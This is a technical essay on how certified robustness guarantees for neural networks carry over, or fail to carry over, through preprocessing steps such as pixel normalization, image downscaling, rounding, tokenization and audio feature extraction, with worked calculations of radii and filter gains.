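# Preprocessing and tokenization mismatches between verified models and deployed pipelines

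## What a certificate covers, and the code that runs before the model

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace much of the interest in it to the finding that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the label a classifier assigns. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out, because even a small image has too many slight variations to try them all, whereas a proof can cover every one.

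The proof, though, covers a function on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A deployed system starts from a *raw input*, such as an image file, a camera frame or a character string. *Preprocessing* is all the code between that raw input and the model's first layer. Most of it is routine (decoding, resizing, dividing by 255, cutting text into pieces), but it determines which tensor the model gets. A proof that omits this code, or assumes a different version from the one in production, can be correct and still not hold for the deployed system.

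### What a verifier proves

Take a classifier f that turns a tensor z into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score as the label. A *verifier* is a program that receives f, a reference tensor z0 and a radius r, and tries to prove this statement:

for every z with ‖z − z0‖ ≤ r, f gives z the same label as z0.

The tensors within distance r of z0 form a ball around it. A *certificate* is a proof of a statement about this ball, or a guarantee that the statement holds with high probability. The *certified radius* is the size of the ball in a stated norm and stated units. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lets a verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A complete verifier answers "true" whenever the statement is true, so an incomplete one may miss some certificates. A sound verifier answers "true" only if the statement is true. If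 a verifier is unsound, none of its certificates can be relied on.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large a change is. Suppose a gray picture has just three pixels, with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and somebody changes them to 103, 150 and 196. The differences are 3, 0 and −4. The largest change to any one pixel, written L∞, is 4. The Euclidean length of the change, written L2, is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. The number of changed pixels, written L0, is 2. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but the name has stuck.)

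A radius means little without its norm and units. The L∞ ball of radius 4 around the original picture contains the picture in which all three pixels are 4 steps brighter, but the L2 ball of radius 5 does not, because the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is about 6.9. Dividing every brightness by 255 reduces the size of the earlier two-pixel edit to about 0.016 in L∞ and 0.020 in L2, while its L0 count stays at 2.

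In practice, a verification problem is stored in two files. The first holds the network in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models. The second holds a query in VNN-LIB, a language for stating bounds on the network's input numbers and a forbidden condition on its outputs. The verifier either finds an input within the bounds whose output meets the forbidden condition or proves that none exists. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal syntax, in which an input declaration consists of a name, a number type and a shape. The declaration does not record whether an input value of 0.5 means mid-gray or half a standard deviation above the average red value.

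VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses such pairs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of queries, about small networks that classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with an L∞ radius of 1/255. Another set, about traffic signs, uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The smallest radius in each set would describe the same change, a single brightness step, if the photograph networks take values from 0 to 1 and the traffic-sign networks take values from 0 to 255. The radii alone are not enough to determine those input ranges.

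### Two ways to obtain a certificate

Verifiers in the narrower sense work through the network's own arithmetic. Bound propagation pushes the whole ball through the layers at once and computes an interval or a tighter linear bound guaranteed to contain each intermediate number. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The proof succeeds if the bounds at the last layer guarantee that the right class has the highest score. These bounds are usually wider than the true ranges, so an attempt can fail on a robust network. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again (branch and bound). Solver-based methods write the network as a system of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample.

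α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first in VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and adds a solver for smaller networks. It is still expensive to run. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks whose training aimed at making them easy to certify, with 10,000 test properties each: α,β-CROWN ran past a limit of 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of the 60,000.

Randomized smoothing leaves the network unanalyzed and changes the classifier instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when one adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. If the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g keeps its label under every change of Euclidean length less than

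R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from many noisy copies of the input, and the certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses in advance.

In return, smoothing assumes nothing about the inside of f, and it was applied to large networks early. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was correct and certified at L2 radius 0.5 for 49% of the test images. For scale, they note that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel or 25 steps in each of 100 pixels.

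For both methods, the ball lies in the certified classifier's input space. If that classifier takes normalized tensors, the radius is a distance between normalized tensors.

### From a photograph to a tensor

TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, provides trained weights for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists the preprocessing for these weights. PyTorch's sample code applies these transforms to a 517-by-606-pixel JPEG in the following steps.

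1. Decoding. The file holds compressed data, and a decoder has to rebuild a grid of pixels from it.
2. Color conversion. JPEG stores brightness and two color differences for the picture. A formula turns these into red, green and blue values, whole numbers from 0 to 255. The photograph is now 939,906 numbers.
3. Resizing. For the newer of two sets of weights, the library shrinks the picture until its shorter side measures 232 pixels and the longer one roughly 272. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, by a rule known as bilinear interpolation.
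4. Cropping. The central square of 224 by 224 pixels stays and the borders go, which leaves 150,528 numbers.
5. Type conversion and scaling. Whole numbers become floating-point numbers between 0 and 1.
6. Normalization. The library subtracts a mean from each color channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 in the previous step and about 0.074 in this one. *Pixel normalization* means the scaling and this step together.
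7. Layout. The numbers go into memory in a fixed order. PyTorch puts the channel before height and width, while other models want it last.

Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, went through much the same list when they tried to reproduce published accuracies, and they stress that mistakes can go unnoticed. A tensor with the wrong dimensions stops the program, but if the red and blue channels are swapped, a crop is forgotten or a different interpolation rule is used, the model still runs and gets some predictions wrong. They call mistakes of the second kind "silent errors".

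One VNN-COMP benchmark uses an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and its queries perturb anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 inputs. A 224-by-224 color crop has exactly that many values, so the queries apply to images that have already been resized and cropped, and whose pixels generally differ from those of the original photograph.

### From a sentence to tokens

Text needs a *tokenizer*, a program that turns a character string into the sequence of vocabulary numbers, or tokens, that a language model reads. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation divides tokenization into four stages: normalizer, pre-tokenizer, model and post-processor.

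The sentence "The café is closed." arrives as bytes, which a decoder turns into characters. The é may be one character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, and the two look alike on a screen. *Unicode normalization* rewrites equivalent character sequences into one standard form, such as NFC or NFKC, and a normalizer may also lowercase the text. A pipeline may skip this stage, which Hugging Face's *Components* page lists as optional.

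Next, the pre-tokenizer splits the string into words. Whitespace is the most common place to split, according to docs.rs' *Crate tokenizers*. The stage called the "model" (a subword algorithm such as byte-pair encoding, not the language model itself) then breaks words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. For example, it might break "closed" into "clos" and "ed". The post-processor adds anything else the language model needs, such as start and end markers.

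Token numbers are arbitrary, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 9,000, and a ball of token numbers would be useless. A norm only makes sense after the language model's first layer has looked up a vector for each token, so verification of text classifiers tends to start late in the pipeline. In safeNLP, the VNN-COMP benchmark for sentence classification, a separate network named Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier receives only a small two-layer classifier on 30-dimensional vectors. For each sentence, the input set is the smallest box around the vectors of many rewordings that keep its meaning. A certificate covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a rewording that wasn't used to build the box may fall outside it and so not be covered.

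### From the tensor back to the raw input

P is the preprocessing that the verification assumed, and P' is the preprocessing that production runs. On a raw input x, the deployed system computes f(P'(x)), where f is the model. The certificate covers only the behavior of f on a ball around z0 = P(x0), where x0 is the reference photograph or sentence.

The owner of the system, however, wants to know whether f(P'(x)) keeps its label for every raw input x in some set around x0, such as all slightly noisier copies of the photograph. The certificate guarantees this if P'(x) lies inside the certified ball for every such x. This requirement can be written as an inequality, called the transfer condition. The central question is what a proof about f on tensors implies for raw inputs, and how much of the certified radius remains after accounting for the preprocessing code. Cordeiro and colleagues call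 the missing link between properties of real-world objects and properties of vectors the embedding gap, and they include normalization and resizing among the functions that cause it.

Even within the function f, the verified model can differ from the deployed one. Verifiers mostly analyze the network in exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behavior that these rounding differences trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs. File conversion can also introduce differences. *TorchLean* (2026) describes how the model's meaning can shift at each step of the standard route from training code through an exported file to the verifier. Roy and colleagues add that the older VNN-LIB handled only one network at a time, so users merged several into one file and verified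 something other than what they deployed. These problems all arise inside f, whereas preprocessing happens before f, so a preprocessing mismatch would remain even with exact arithmetic.

That gap takes three forms, which need different remedies.

A proof may omit preprocessing, certifying f on a ball of normalized tensors without stating how a file becomes a tensor. This happens, for example, when an ONNX file begins at the model's first layer and the query bounds the numbers entering that layer. The resulting certificate is mathematically sound, but it doesn't include the preprocessing P, which anyone who wants a claim about photographs has to supply to relate the certified tensors to files.

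A proof can also assume one preprocessing function P while production runs another, P'. For ResNet-50, for example, TorchVision resizes images to 256 for the older weights and to 232 for the newer ones before taking the same 224-pixel crop. A team that upgrades the weights but keeps the old resizing code gives the model images in which everything is about 10% larger than it should be, and gets no error message. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that there is no standard way to preprocess, that the correct method can vary even between versions of the weights, and that using the wrong one may reduce accuracy or produce incorrect outputs.

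Finally, an attacker can exploit preprocessing even when P and P' agree to the last bit. Some resizing routines ignore most of the pixels when they shrink a large picture. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker edits the few pixels the routine uses, so that the downscaled picture shows something different from the full-size one. A certificate around the downscaled picture may be valid, but it protects the label of a picture that the person viewing the file never saw. Comparing P with P' cannot reveal this problem, so the defense has to change the resizing or restrict which files the system accepts.

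## From normalized values back to pixel values

Pixel normalization is the last arithmetic step before the model and the easiest preprocessing step to reverse. With the usual ImageNet constants, it multiplies distances by more than four, so a radius certified on normalized values must be converted back to pixel values before it can describe a change to a photograph.

In a channel with mean μ and standard deviation s, normalization maps a pixel value u on the 0-to-1 scale to z = (u − μ)/s. If u changes by δ, z changes by δ/s, regardless of μ. Conversely, a change of at most r in z is a change of at most r·s in u, or 255·r·s brightness levels. The conversions below apply this formula and are not taken from any paper.

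With the ImageNet constants, an L∞ bound of 0.03 in normalized units allows a red value to change by up to 0.03 × 0.229 × 255 = 1.75 levels, a green value (s = 0.224) by up to 1.71, and a blue value (s = 0.225) by up to 1.72. A bound of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale allows 7.65 levels in every channel, so mistaking the first bound for the second overstates the guarantee by a factor of about 4.4.

Converting to pixel values also changes the region's shape. A cube of normalized tensors becomes a box of pixel changes, slightly longer in the red direction. A Euclidean ball of radius r becomes an ellipsoid, the set of changes δ for which the sum of (δᵢ/sᵢ)² is at most r², where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the channel that value i belongs to. A single L2 radius in pixel units has to be that of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid, which is 0.224·r for ImageNet. This understates the ellipsoid's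 extent only slightly in any direction, because ImageNet's three standard deviations are nearly equal. If a camera had a fourth, infrared channel with a standard deviation a tenth of the others, the quoted radius would shrink by nine tenths in all four channels.

### Rounding and clipping

An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so the bound of 1.75 permits a change of one level up or down, as do the bounds for green and blue, whereas 7.65 permits seven. Every normalized bound between 0.0176 and 0.0342 permits the same one-level change in each channel. Below 0.0171, no channel can change, and the only 8-bit image the certificate covers is the reference itself.

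That holds if the 8-bit values go straight into normalization. A resize in between produces fractional values, which the pipeline may then round again. Rounding has no finite gain, meaning there is no limit to the factor by which it can enlarge a change. For example, 127.49 becomes 127 and 127.51 becomes 128, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1. However, rounding adds at most one level to the difference between two values. In normalized units, a level is about 0.0175, more than half of a bound of 0.03.

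Clipping, which forces values back into the range from 0 to 255, is more benign. It never moves two values further apart, so its gain is at most 1. However, the bound can include impossible values when a pixel is already black or white. Around a red pixel value of 0, for example, a bound of 1.75 includes −1.75, which no image file can store. A certificate for the full ball is still correct because it also covers every valid image in the ball. But the verifier may find a counterexample among the impossible values and fail to issue a certificate, even when the property holds for every valid image. Limiting the query's bounds to the legal range avoids this. After normalization, that range is −2.12 to 2.25 for red and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue.

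### Noise before or after normalization

Randomized smoothing certifies a ball in the space where the noise is added. Cohen and colleagues wanted radii "in the original image coordinates", so they added the noise before standardizing the channels. In their released PyTorch code, the first layer of the base classifier standardizes the channels, so the certificate covers this step along with the rest of the classifier.

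The same formula gives a different guarantee in pixel values if the noise is added after normalization instead of before. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 127.5 levels on the 0-to-1 scale, but only about 29 levels when added to normalized values. For the label probabilities in the earlier example, R is 0.64 either way. With noise added before normalization, this radius allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 163 levels. The limit falls to 0.224 × 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 37 levels, when the noise is added afterward.

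Cohen and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their method with older ones, whose networks had been trained on data preprocessed in particular ways. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they followed Wong and colleagues in subtracting the ImageNet means and dividing all three channels by 0.225. The released networks had training settings of 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51 in those units, or 0.035, 0.141 and 0.565 on the 0-to-1 scale. In another comparison, they only subtracted 0.5 from each pixel. They warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in this second comparison are not comparable with those elsewhere in the paper, although subtracting a constant does not change distances. If the pixels were already on the 0-to-1 scale, the warning belongs with the comparison in which they divided by 0.225.

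Adding noise earlier in the pipeline makes the certificate cover more of the code. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to four commercial image-recognition services (from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai) without access to their internals. They added noise to a picture, ran it through a denoising network and sent the result to the service, repeating this 100 times per picture, then took the majority label. The certified classifier therefore includes any resizing and normalization the provider does, even if nobody outside knows what those steps are. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a customer who sends a picture to the service just once doesn't get it.

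Adding noise before normalization still doesn't account for the steps that come before the noise. If a pipeline decodes, resizes and crops a photograph before adding noise, the certified ball contains altered versions of the crop, not of the original file.

### Smoothed audio classifiers

Noise can be added at more stages in an audio pipeline. A recording starts as a waveform, a sequence of amplitude values, which software resamples and scales to a standard loudness. Many classifiers then convert it to log-mel features, a grid of the log energy in each frequency band for each short slice of time. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, argue that a certified radius is underspecified unless researchers report which representation received the noise and what processing followed.

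The experiments tested classifiers on one-second spoken keywords (Speech Commands) and five-second environmental sounds (ESC-50). Adding noise to the waveform certifies a ball of waveforms, while adding it to the log-mel grid certifies a ball of grids, which doesn't correspond to any ball of waveforms because the conversion from waveform to grid is nonlinear and discards information. If the software clips or rescales the noisy waveform, the certificate still covers a ball of waveforms, but it applies to a classifier that includes the clipping or rescaling.

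With σ = 0.02, smoothing the log-mel grid gave a correct label and a nonzero radius for 68.42% of the environmental sounds, against 65.53% for smoothing the waveform. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because 0.02 is an amount of log energy in the first case and of amplitude in the second. They also count every nonzero radius equally, however small. Even if the units matched, I would not read a ranking into the gap, since it is no larger than the ±2.95 points on the waveform figure. On the keywords the order reversed, with 91.59% for log-mel and 92.10% for the waveform.

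Equal radii can mislead as well. At σ = 0.0025, both collections had a median radius of 0.007996. Relative to the recordings, that is a disturbance 83.98 decibels below the signal for the keywords and 90.97 below it for the environmental sounds. By this measure the keywords have the stronger guarantee, because it covers a louder disturbance. Arithmetic on the reported settings accounts for both the shared radius and the difference in decibels. With 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.198σ, or 0.007996, and the median clip in each collection reached that limit. At equal loudness, a fivefold difference in clip length produces the gap of 6.99 decibels. Neither the radius nor the gap shows that one classifier is more robust than the other.

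At σ = 0.0025, clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 reduced the share of sounds with a correct label and a nonzero radius from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. Park and colleagues found that the clipped waveform was more than 230 times as far from the clean one as the noisy waveform was before clipping. Much of this probably comes from their scaling. The decibel figures imply waveforms with a root-mean-square level of 1, and clipping those at 1 cuts off the peaks of the recording itself. Rescaling the noisy waveform to its original average loudness changed almost nothing.

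Their remedy is a reporting contract with four entries: the representation, the perturbation, any processing after the perturbation, and the scale on which the radius is measured. For an image classifier, the entries might be "224-by-224 crop with values from 0 to 1; Gaussian noise; channel standardization; L2 radius on the 0-to-1 scale".

### The transfer condition

With the units settled, the effect of a mismatch between P and P' comes down to two numbers. One is the gain of P', written g from here on (the letter no longer means a smoothed classifier). The other is the mismatch m = ‖P'(x0) − P(x0)‖, the distance between the tensors that the two versions of the code make from the same reference file. For any other raw input x, the triangle inequality gives

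‖P'(x) − P(x0)‖ ≤ ‖P'(x) − P'(x0)‖ + ‖P'(x0) − P(x0)‖ ≤ g·‖x − x0‖ + m.

The deployed tensor lies inside the certified ball of radius r if the right-hand side is at most r, that is, if

‖x − x0‖ ≤ (r − m)/g.

This is the transfer condition. When m exceeds r, the production pipeline turns even the unmodified reference file into a tensor outside the ball, so the condition provides no guarantee.

Dividing by g has a published precedent. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) adds the noise partway through a network to save computing time, then carries the radius back through the earlier layers. If those layers stretch distances by at most a factor of L, dividing a radius certified at their output by L gives a certified radius at their input. Zeng and colleagues also note that a larger L adds no robustness, since multiplying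 the input by L would have the same effect. Normalization is such a multiplication, with g = 1/0.224, or about 4.46, for ImageNet. Their theorem has no m because the same layers run during certification and use. Resizing also has a gain, which depends on the routine and the norm.

A small error in the constants can make m larger than r. Suppose a team certifies with the ImageNet standard deviations but deploys code that divides every channel by 0.225, as in the comparison with Wong and colleagues. After normalization, a red value u differs between the two versions by 0.0776 × |u − 0.485|, which reaches 0.040 for a fully red or white pixel. With r = 0.03 in L∞, any picture with a red value of 223 or more, or of 25 or less, has m > r and loses its guarantee. For a picture with m = 0.01, the condition still covers changes of up to 1.15 levels. At m = 0.015 it covers only 0.86 of a level, which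 allows no change to an 8-bit file because its values are whole levels.

In L2, tiny differences add up over the whole image. Suppose verification keeps the fractional values after a resize and production rounds them to whole levels. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and ½, their Euclidean length over the 150,528 values of a crop is typically √(150,528/12) = 112 levels, or 0.44 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nobody could see this difference, but it reduces a certified radius of 0.5 to 0.06 before the division by g.

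The label would probably survive that rounding, but the team can no longer prove it. The transfer condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for a mismatch that points straight at the nearest decision boundary, and nothing steers rounding errors in that direction.

### Certificates computed offline and at run time

A certificate computed before deployment applies to a reference file that the team processed with P. To use it in production, the team needs m, which it can measure by running P and P' on that file and subtracting the results. Files that users send later have no certificates of their own. For those files, certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate, and it assumes the same preprocessing as in the test.

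The alternative is to certify at run time, around the tensor that the model has received. The center of the ball is then P'(x), so m = 0 and the guarantee for raw inputs has radius r/g. If an attacker altered the file by less than r/g, the model would give the original file the same label. Even with m = 0, the model may give a wrong label if the pipeline uses the wrong constants or swaps color channels, and the certificate would show only that this wrong label is stable.

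Computing certificates at run time is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, whereas a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Certifying with only 100 copies is possible, but at σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.1%, the radius would be at most about 0.38, even if every copy got the same label. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is about 0.95.

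## How perturbation bounds pass through image downscaling

A pipeline usually shrinks a photograph before normalizing it. The resize computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of source pixels, and the *resampling filter* is the set of weights it uses. Because these sums are linear, the resize acts as a matrix, and its gain (the g in the transfer condition) depends only on the weights. The matrix has fewer rows than columns, so some changes to a photograph cancel out and never reach the model. Figures below without a named source are calculations from the filter weights.

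### The matrix behind a resize

Suppose a routine shrinks a row of eight pixels to four by averaging the first and second pixels, the third and fourth, and so on. This can be written as a matrix A with four rows and eight columns, with two entries of ½ in each row. If the source changes by δ, the output changes by Aδ, whatever the original pixel values. The weights in each row add to 1, so a uniformly gray picture keeps its brightness.

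The usual downscaling routines filter along each row and then down each column, so the gain for the whole image is the product of the gains along the two axes, in both L∞ and L2.

Downscaling filters differ in shape and in how many source pixels they use. Without *antialiasing*, a routine uses the same small number of source pixels around each sampling point, whatever the scaling factor. For example, when shrinking an image by a factor of 8, bilinear interpolation uses only two of every eight pixels along each axis. Antialiasing widens the filter in proportion to the factor, so that every source pixel contributes.

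### How much the largest change can grow

If no source pixel changes by more than δ, an output pixel changes by at most δ times the sum of its absolute weights. It reaches this bound when every source pixel changes by δ with the same sign as its weight. The L∞ gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the downscaling matrix.

Nearest-neighbor sampling, block averaging and bilinear interpolation have no negative weights, so the absolute weights add up to 1 and the gain is 1. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that this holds for every filter without negative weights. They conclude that, under such a filter, an attacker allowed to change each pixel of the full-size image by up to 4 levels can do no more to the model than one allowed to change each pixel of the downscaled image by the same amount.

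Bicubic interpolation can enlarge a perturbation because its outer weights are negative, which keeps edges sharp. When it halves an image without antialiasing, the four weights along each axis are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25, so raising the two middle pixels by 4 levels and lowering the outer two by 4 raises the output by 5. In two dimensions the gain is 1.25², or 1.5625, so a perturbation of 4 levels can grow to 6.25.

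With antialiasing, the halving filter has eight weights, (−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3)/256. Their absolute values sum to 304/256, or about 1.19, per axis and about 1.41 in two dimensions. The common three-lobed Lanczos filter is wider and has more negative weights, so its sums are larger, about 1.40 per axis and 1.97 in two dimensions.

### How much the Euclidean length can grow

Averaging blocks of s by s pixels has a Euclidean gain of 1/s. The shortest change that moves a block's average by 1 raises all s² pixels by 1, and it has length s. No filter whose weights add up to 1 can have a smaller gain, because brightening every input pixel equally brightens every output pixel by the same amount, while the number of pixels falls by a factor of s².

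Nearest-neighbor sampling copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. Its gain is 1 at every downscaling factor, since an attacker can put the whole perturbation on the copied pixels.

For bilinear interpolation without antialiasing, the gain depends on whether the downscaling factor s is even or odd. With half-pixel centers, each output pixel is sampled at the center of the s × s block of source pixels it replaces. If s is even, that point is the corner shared by four source pixels, each of which gets a weight of ¼, and the gain is ½. If s is odd, the point is the center of a single source pixel, which gets a weight of 1, so the gain is 1 and the result is the same as nearest-neighbor sampling. A tensor radius of 0.5 therefore becomes a raw radius of 1.0 at a factor of 2, 0.5 at a factor of 3 and 1.0 at a factor of 4. Block averaging gives 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 at the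 same factors.

The four-weight bicubic filter needs more care because neighboring outputs share source pixels. When downscaling by a factor of 2, its gain is about 0.78, and the worst change alternates in sign from one output pixel to the next. Antialiasing reduces the gain to ½.

The table converts two radii certified on a resized picture (4 levels in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 on the 0-to-1 scale) into radii for a photograph twice as wide and twice as high. It ignores rounding and assumes that verification and production use the same filter.

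| Filter at a factor of 2 | L∞ gain | Raw L∞ radius | L2 gain | Raw L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 4 levels | 1 | 0.50 |
| Block averaging | 1 | 4 levels | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Bilinear, with or without antialiasing | 1 | 4 levels | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Bicubic without antialiasing | 1.56 | 2.56 levels | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Bicubic with antialiasing | 1.41 | 2.84 levels | 0.5 | 1.00 |
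| Lanczos with antialiasing | 1.97 | 2.03 levels | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The gains of successive pipeline steps multiply. The earlier bound of 0.03 on ImageNet-normalized values allows a change of 1.71 levels in the green channel of the resized picture. If the pipeline downscales with four-weight bicubic, that corresponds to 1.10 levels in the original photograph, so values in an 8-bit file can change by one level. With Lanczos, the limit is 0.87 of a level, which is too small to allow any change to an 8-bit file.

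### When the resized picture has 8-bit values

Many resizing routines round their output to whole levels, which has little effect on L∞ bounds. If ties always round up, two values at most k levels apart, with k a whole number, are still at most k apart after rounding. It is therefore enough to round the tensor radius down to whole levels before dividing by the gain. The radius of 4 levels in the table is unchanged. The green channel's radius of 1.71 levels becomes 1, and dividing that by 1.5625 gives 0.64, which is too small to allow any change to an 8-bit file.

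A routine that also rounds between the row and column passes can increase the change further. With Lanczos, a change of 2 levels becomes at most 2.81 after the first pass, which may round to 3. The second pass turns 3 into at most 4.21, which may round to 5. The result can fall outside a radius of 4, even though the original change was within the raw radius of 2.03 given in the table.

In L2, rounding can undo the whole benefit of averaging. Raising one pixel in a 2-by-2 block by one level raises the average by a quarter of a level. If the average was a quarter of a level below a rounding threshold, the output jumps by a full level. An attacker who does this in 16,256 separate blocks changes both the original and the resized image by 127.5 levels in Euclidean length. On 8-bit files, the gain of 2-by-2 averaging followed by rounding is therefore 1 instead of ½, and the certified radius of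 0.5 stays at 0.5. A 224-by-224 color crop has 150,528 such blocks, and if their sums are evenly spread, a one-level change can push about half of them across a rounding threshold.

### Does higher resolution bring larger certificates?

A fixed Euclidean radius looks less impressive on a large image than on a small one, because the change can be spread over more pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that a large image also tolerates more noise, so a smoothed classifier can use a larger σ, and its certified radius grows in proportion. In their example, a hummingbird with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 is easy to recognize at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

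They also prove a version of this claim. Suppose a smoothed classifier for small images uses noise σ and certifies a radius R. To classify images twice as wide and high, we can add noise of 2σ to every pixel, average each 2-by-2 block and pass the result to the base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the base classifier receives the same noise as before and returns the same labels with the same probabilities. The certified radius is proportional to the noise level at the input, which has doubled, so it becomes 2R.

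This agrees with dividing R by the gain of ½ and rests on the same assumptions. The small image must be the exact block average of the large one. Nearest-neighbor sampling would leave the noise at full strength, so neither σ nor the radius could double. Four-weight bicubic would correlate the noise in neighboring outputs, which the small classifier's certificate doesn't cover. Rounding is less of a problem here than in the last example because the noise is added before the resize, so the certified classifier includes the rounding. The label probabilities must be estimated with rounding in place, and the resize must accept fractional inputs.

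The finer detail in the large picture also adds nothing to the proof, because the classifier uses only the block averages. The doubled radius describes the same decisions on a larger distance scale. For example, brightening every pixel by one level gives a perturbation with twice the norm on the large picture, so the guarantee against it is no stronger than before.

A Euclidean radius is converted to an L∞ radius by dividing it by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that smoothing can hardly do better than this. For a 224-by-224 color image, √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees about a third of an 8-bit intensity level per pixel. Doubling the width and height doubles both the radius and √d, so the per-pixel guarantee stays the same.

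Certifying a change of up to 8 levels per pixel, a common benchmark for attacks, would require a Euclidean radius of about 12.2 in the smaller picture. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet table is 3.0, at which 12% of the test images were still correctly classified and certified. According to Blum and colleagues, any noise distribution that certifies a fixed L∞ radius for every possible base classifier needs a variance per pixel that grows linearly with d, so in large enough pictures the noise overwhelms the image content.

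### How small changes fare in practice

The gain describes the worst case, and most changes shrink more. With 2-by-2 averaging, the worst-case change keeps half its Euclidean length. Independent noise across a photograph keeps only a quarter, because averaging halves the noise's amplitude and leaves a quarter of the pixels.

Guo and colleagues measured this effect on small perturbations that photographers add to their own pictures to make AI editing tools fail on them. Shared photographs often have 10 megapixels or more, and the tools shrink them by a factor the owner doesn't know. In an idealized model of antialiased shrinking by a factor s, a perturbation with equal strength at all spatial frequencies keeps 1/s² of its energy per pixel, and so 1/s of its amplitude.

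They measure success by comparing the edits of the protected and unprotected photographs using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. On 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by 0.157 without downscaling, 0.077 with downscaling by a factor of 2, and 0.044 by a factor of 3. If the change were proportional to 1/s, where s is the downscaling factor, the last two values would be 0.079 and 0.052. The match is loose evidence, since LPIPS need not be proportional to the perturbation's amplitude.

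Other perturbations survived downscaling much better. Guo and colleagues optimized their perturbation over a range of downscaling factors, focusing mostly on the factor at which it was currently weakest. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel, it changed the edits of one tool by 0.46 to 0.52 at every tested factor from 2 to 8. Over the same range, the effect of an older method, which computed its perturbation at about one megapixel and enlarged it to full size, fell from 0.189 to 0.077. The results differ because downscaling averages out fine grain but leaves broad, smooth variations almost intact. An attacker can choose smooth variations, so the transfer condition needs the worst-case gain rather than the shrinkage of typical noise.

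### Changes that cancel out

Resizing an image from 448 by 448 to 224 by 224 reduces 602,112 color values to 150,528. Before rounding, the resize is linear, so at least 451,584 independent changes to the large image leave the small one unchanged. These changes and their combinations form the *null space* of the resize. For block averaging, the simplest such change raises one pixel by one level and lowers its neighbor in the same block by one.

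The four-pixel pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) also cancels under the antialiased bicubic filter, even though the filter's eight weights overlap from one output to the next. The filter moves two source pixels at a time, so a pattern that starts at the right parity can overlap it in only five positions. The sums below are in units of 1/256.

| Part of the filter that the pattern meets | Sum |
|---|---|
| Weights 1 and 2 (end of the pattern) | −9 + 9 = 0 |
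| Weights 1 to 4 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| Weights 3 to 6 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| Weights 5 to 8 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| Weights 7 and 8 (start of the pattern) | −9 + 9 = 0 |

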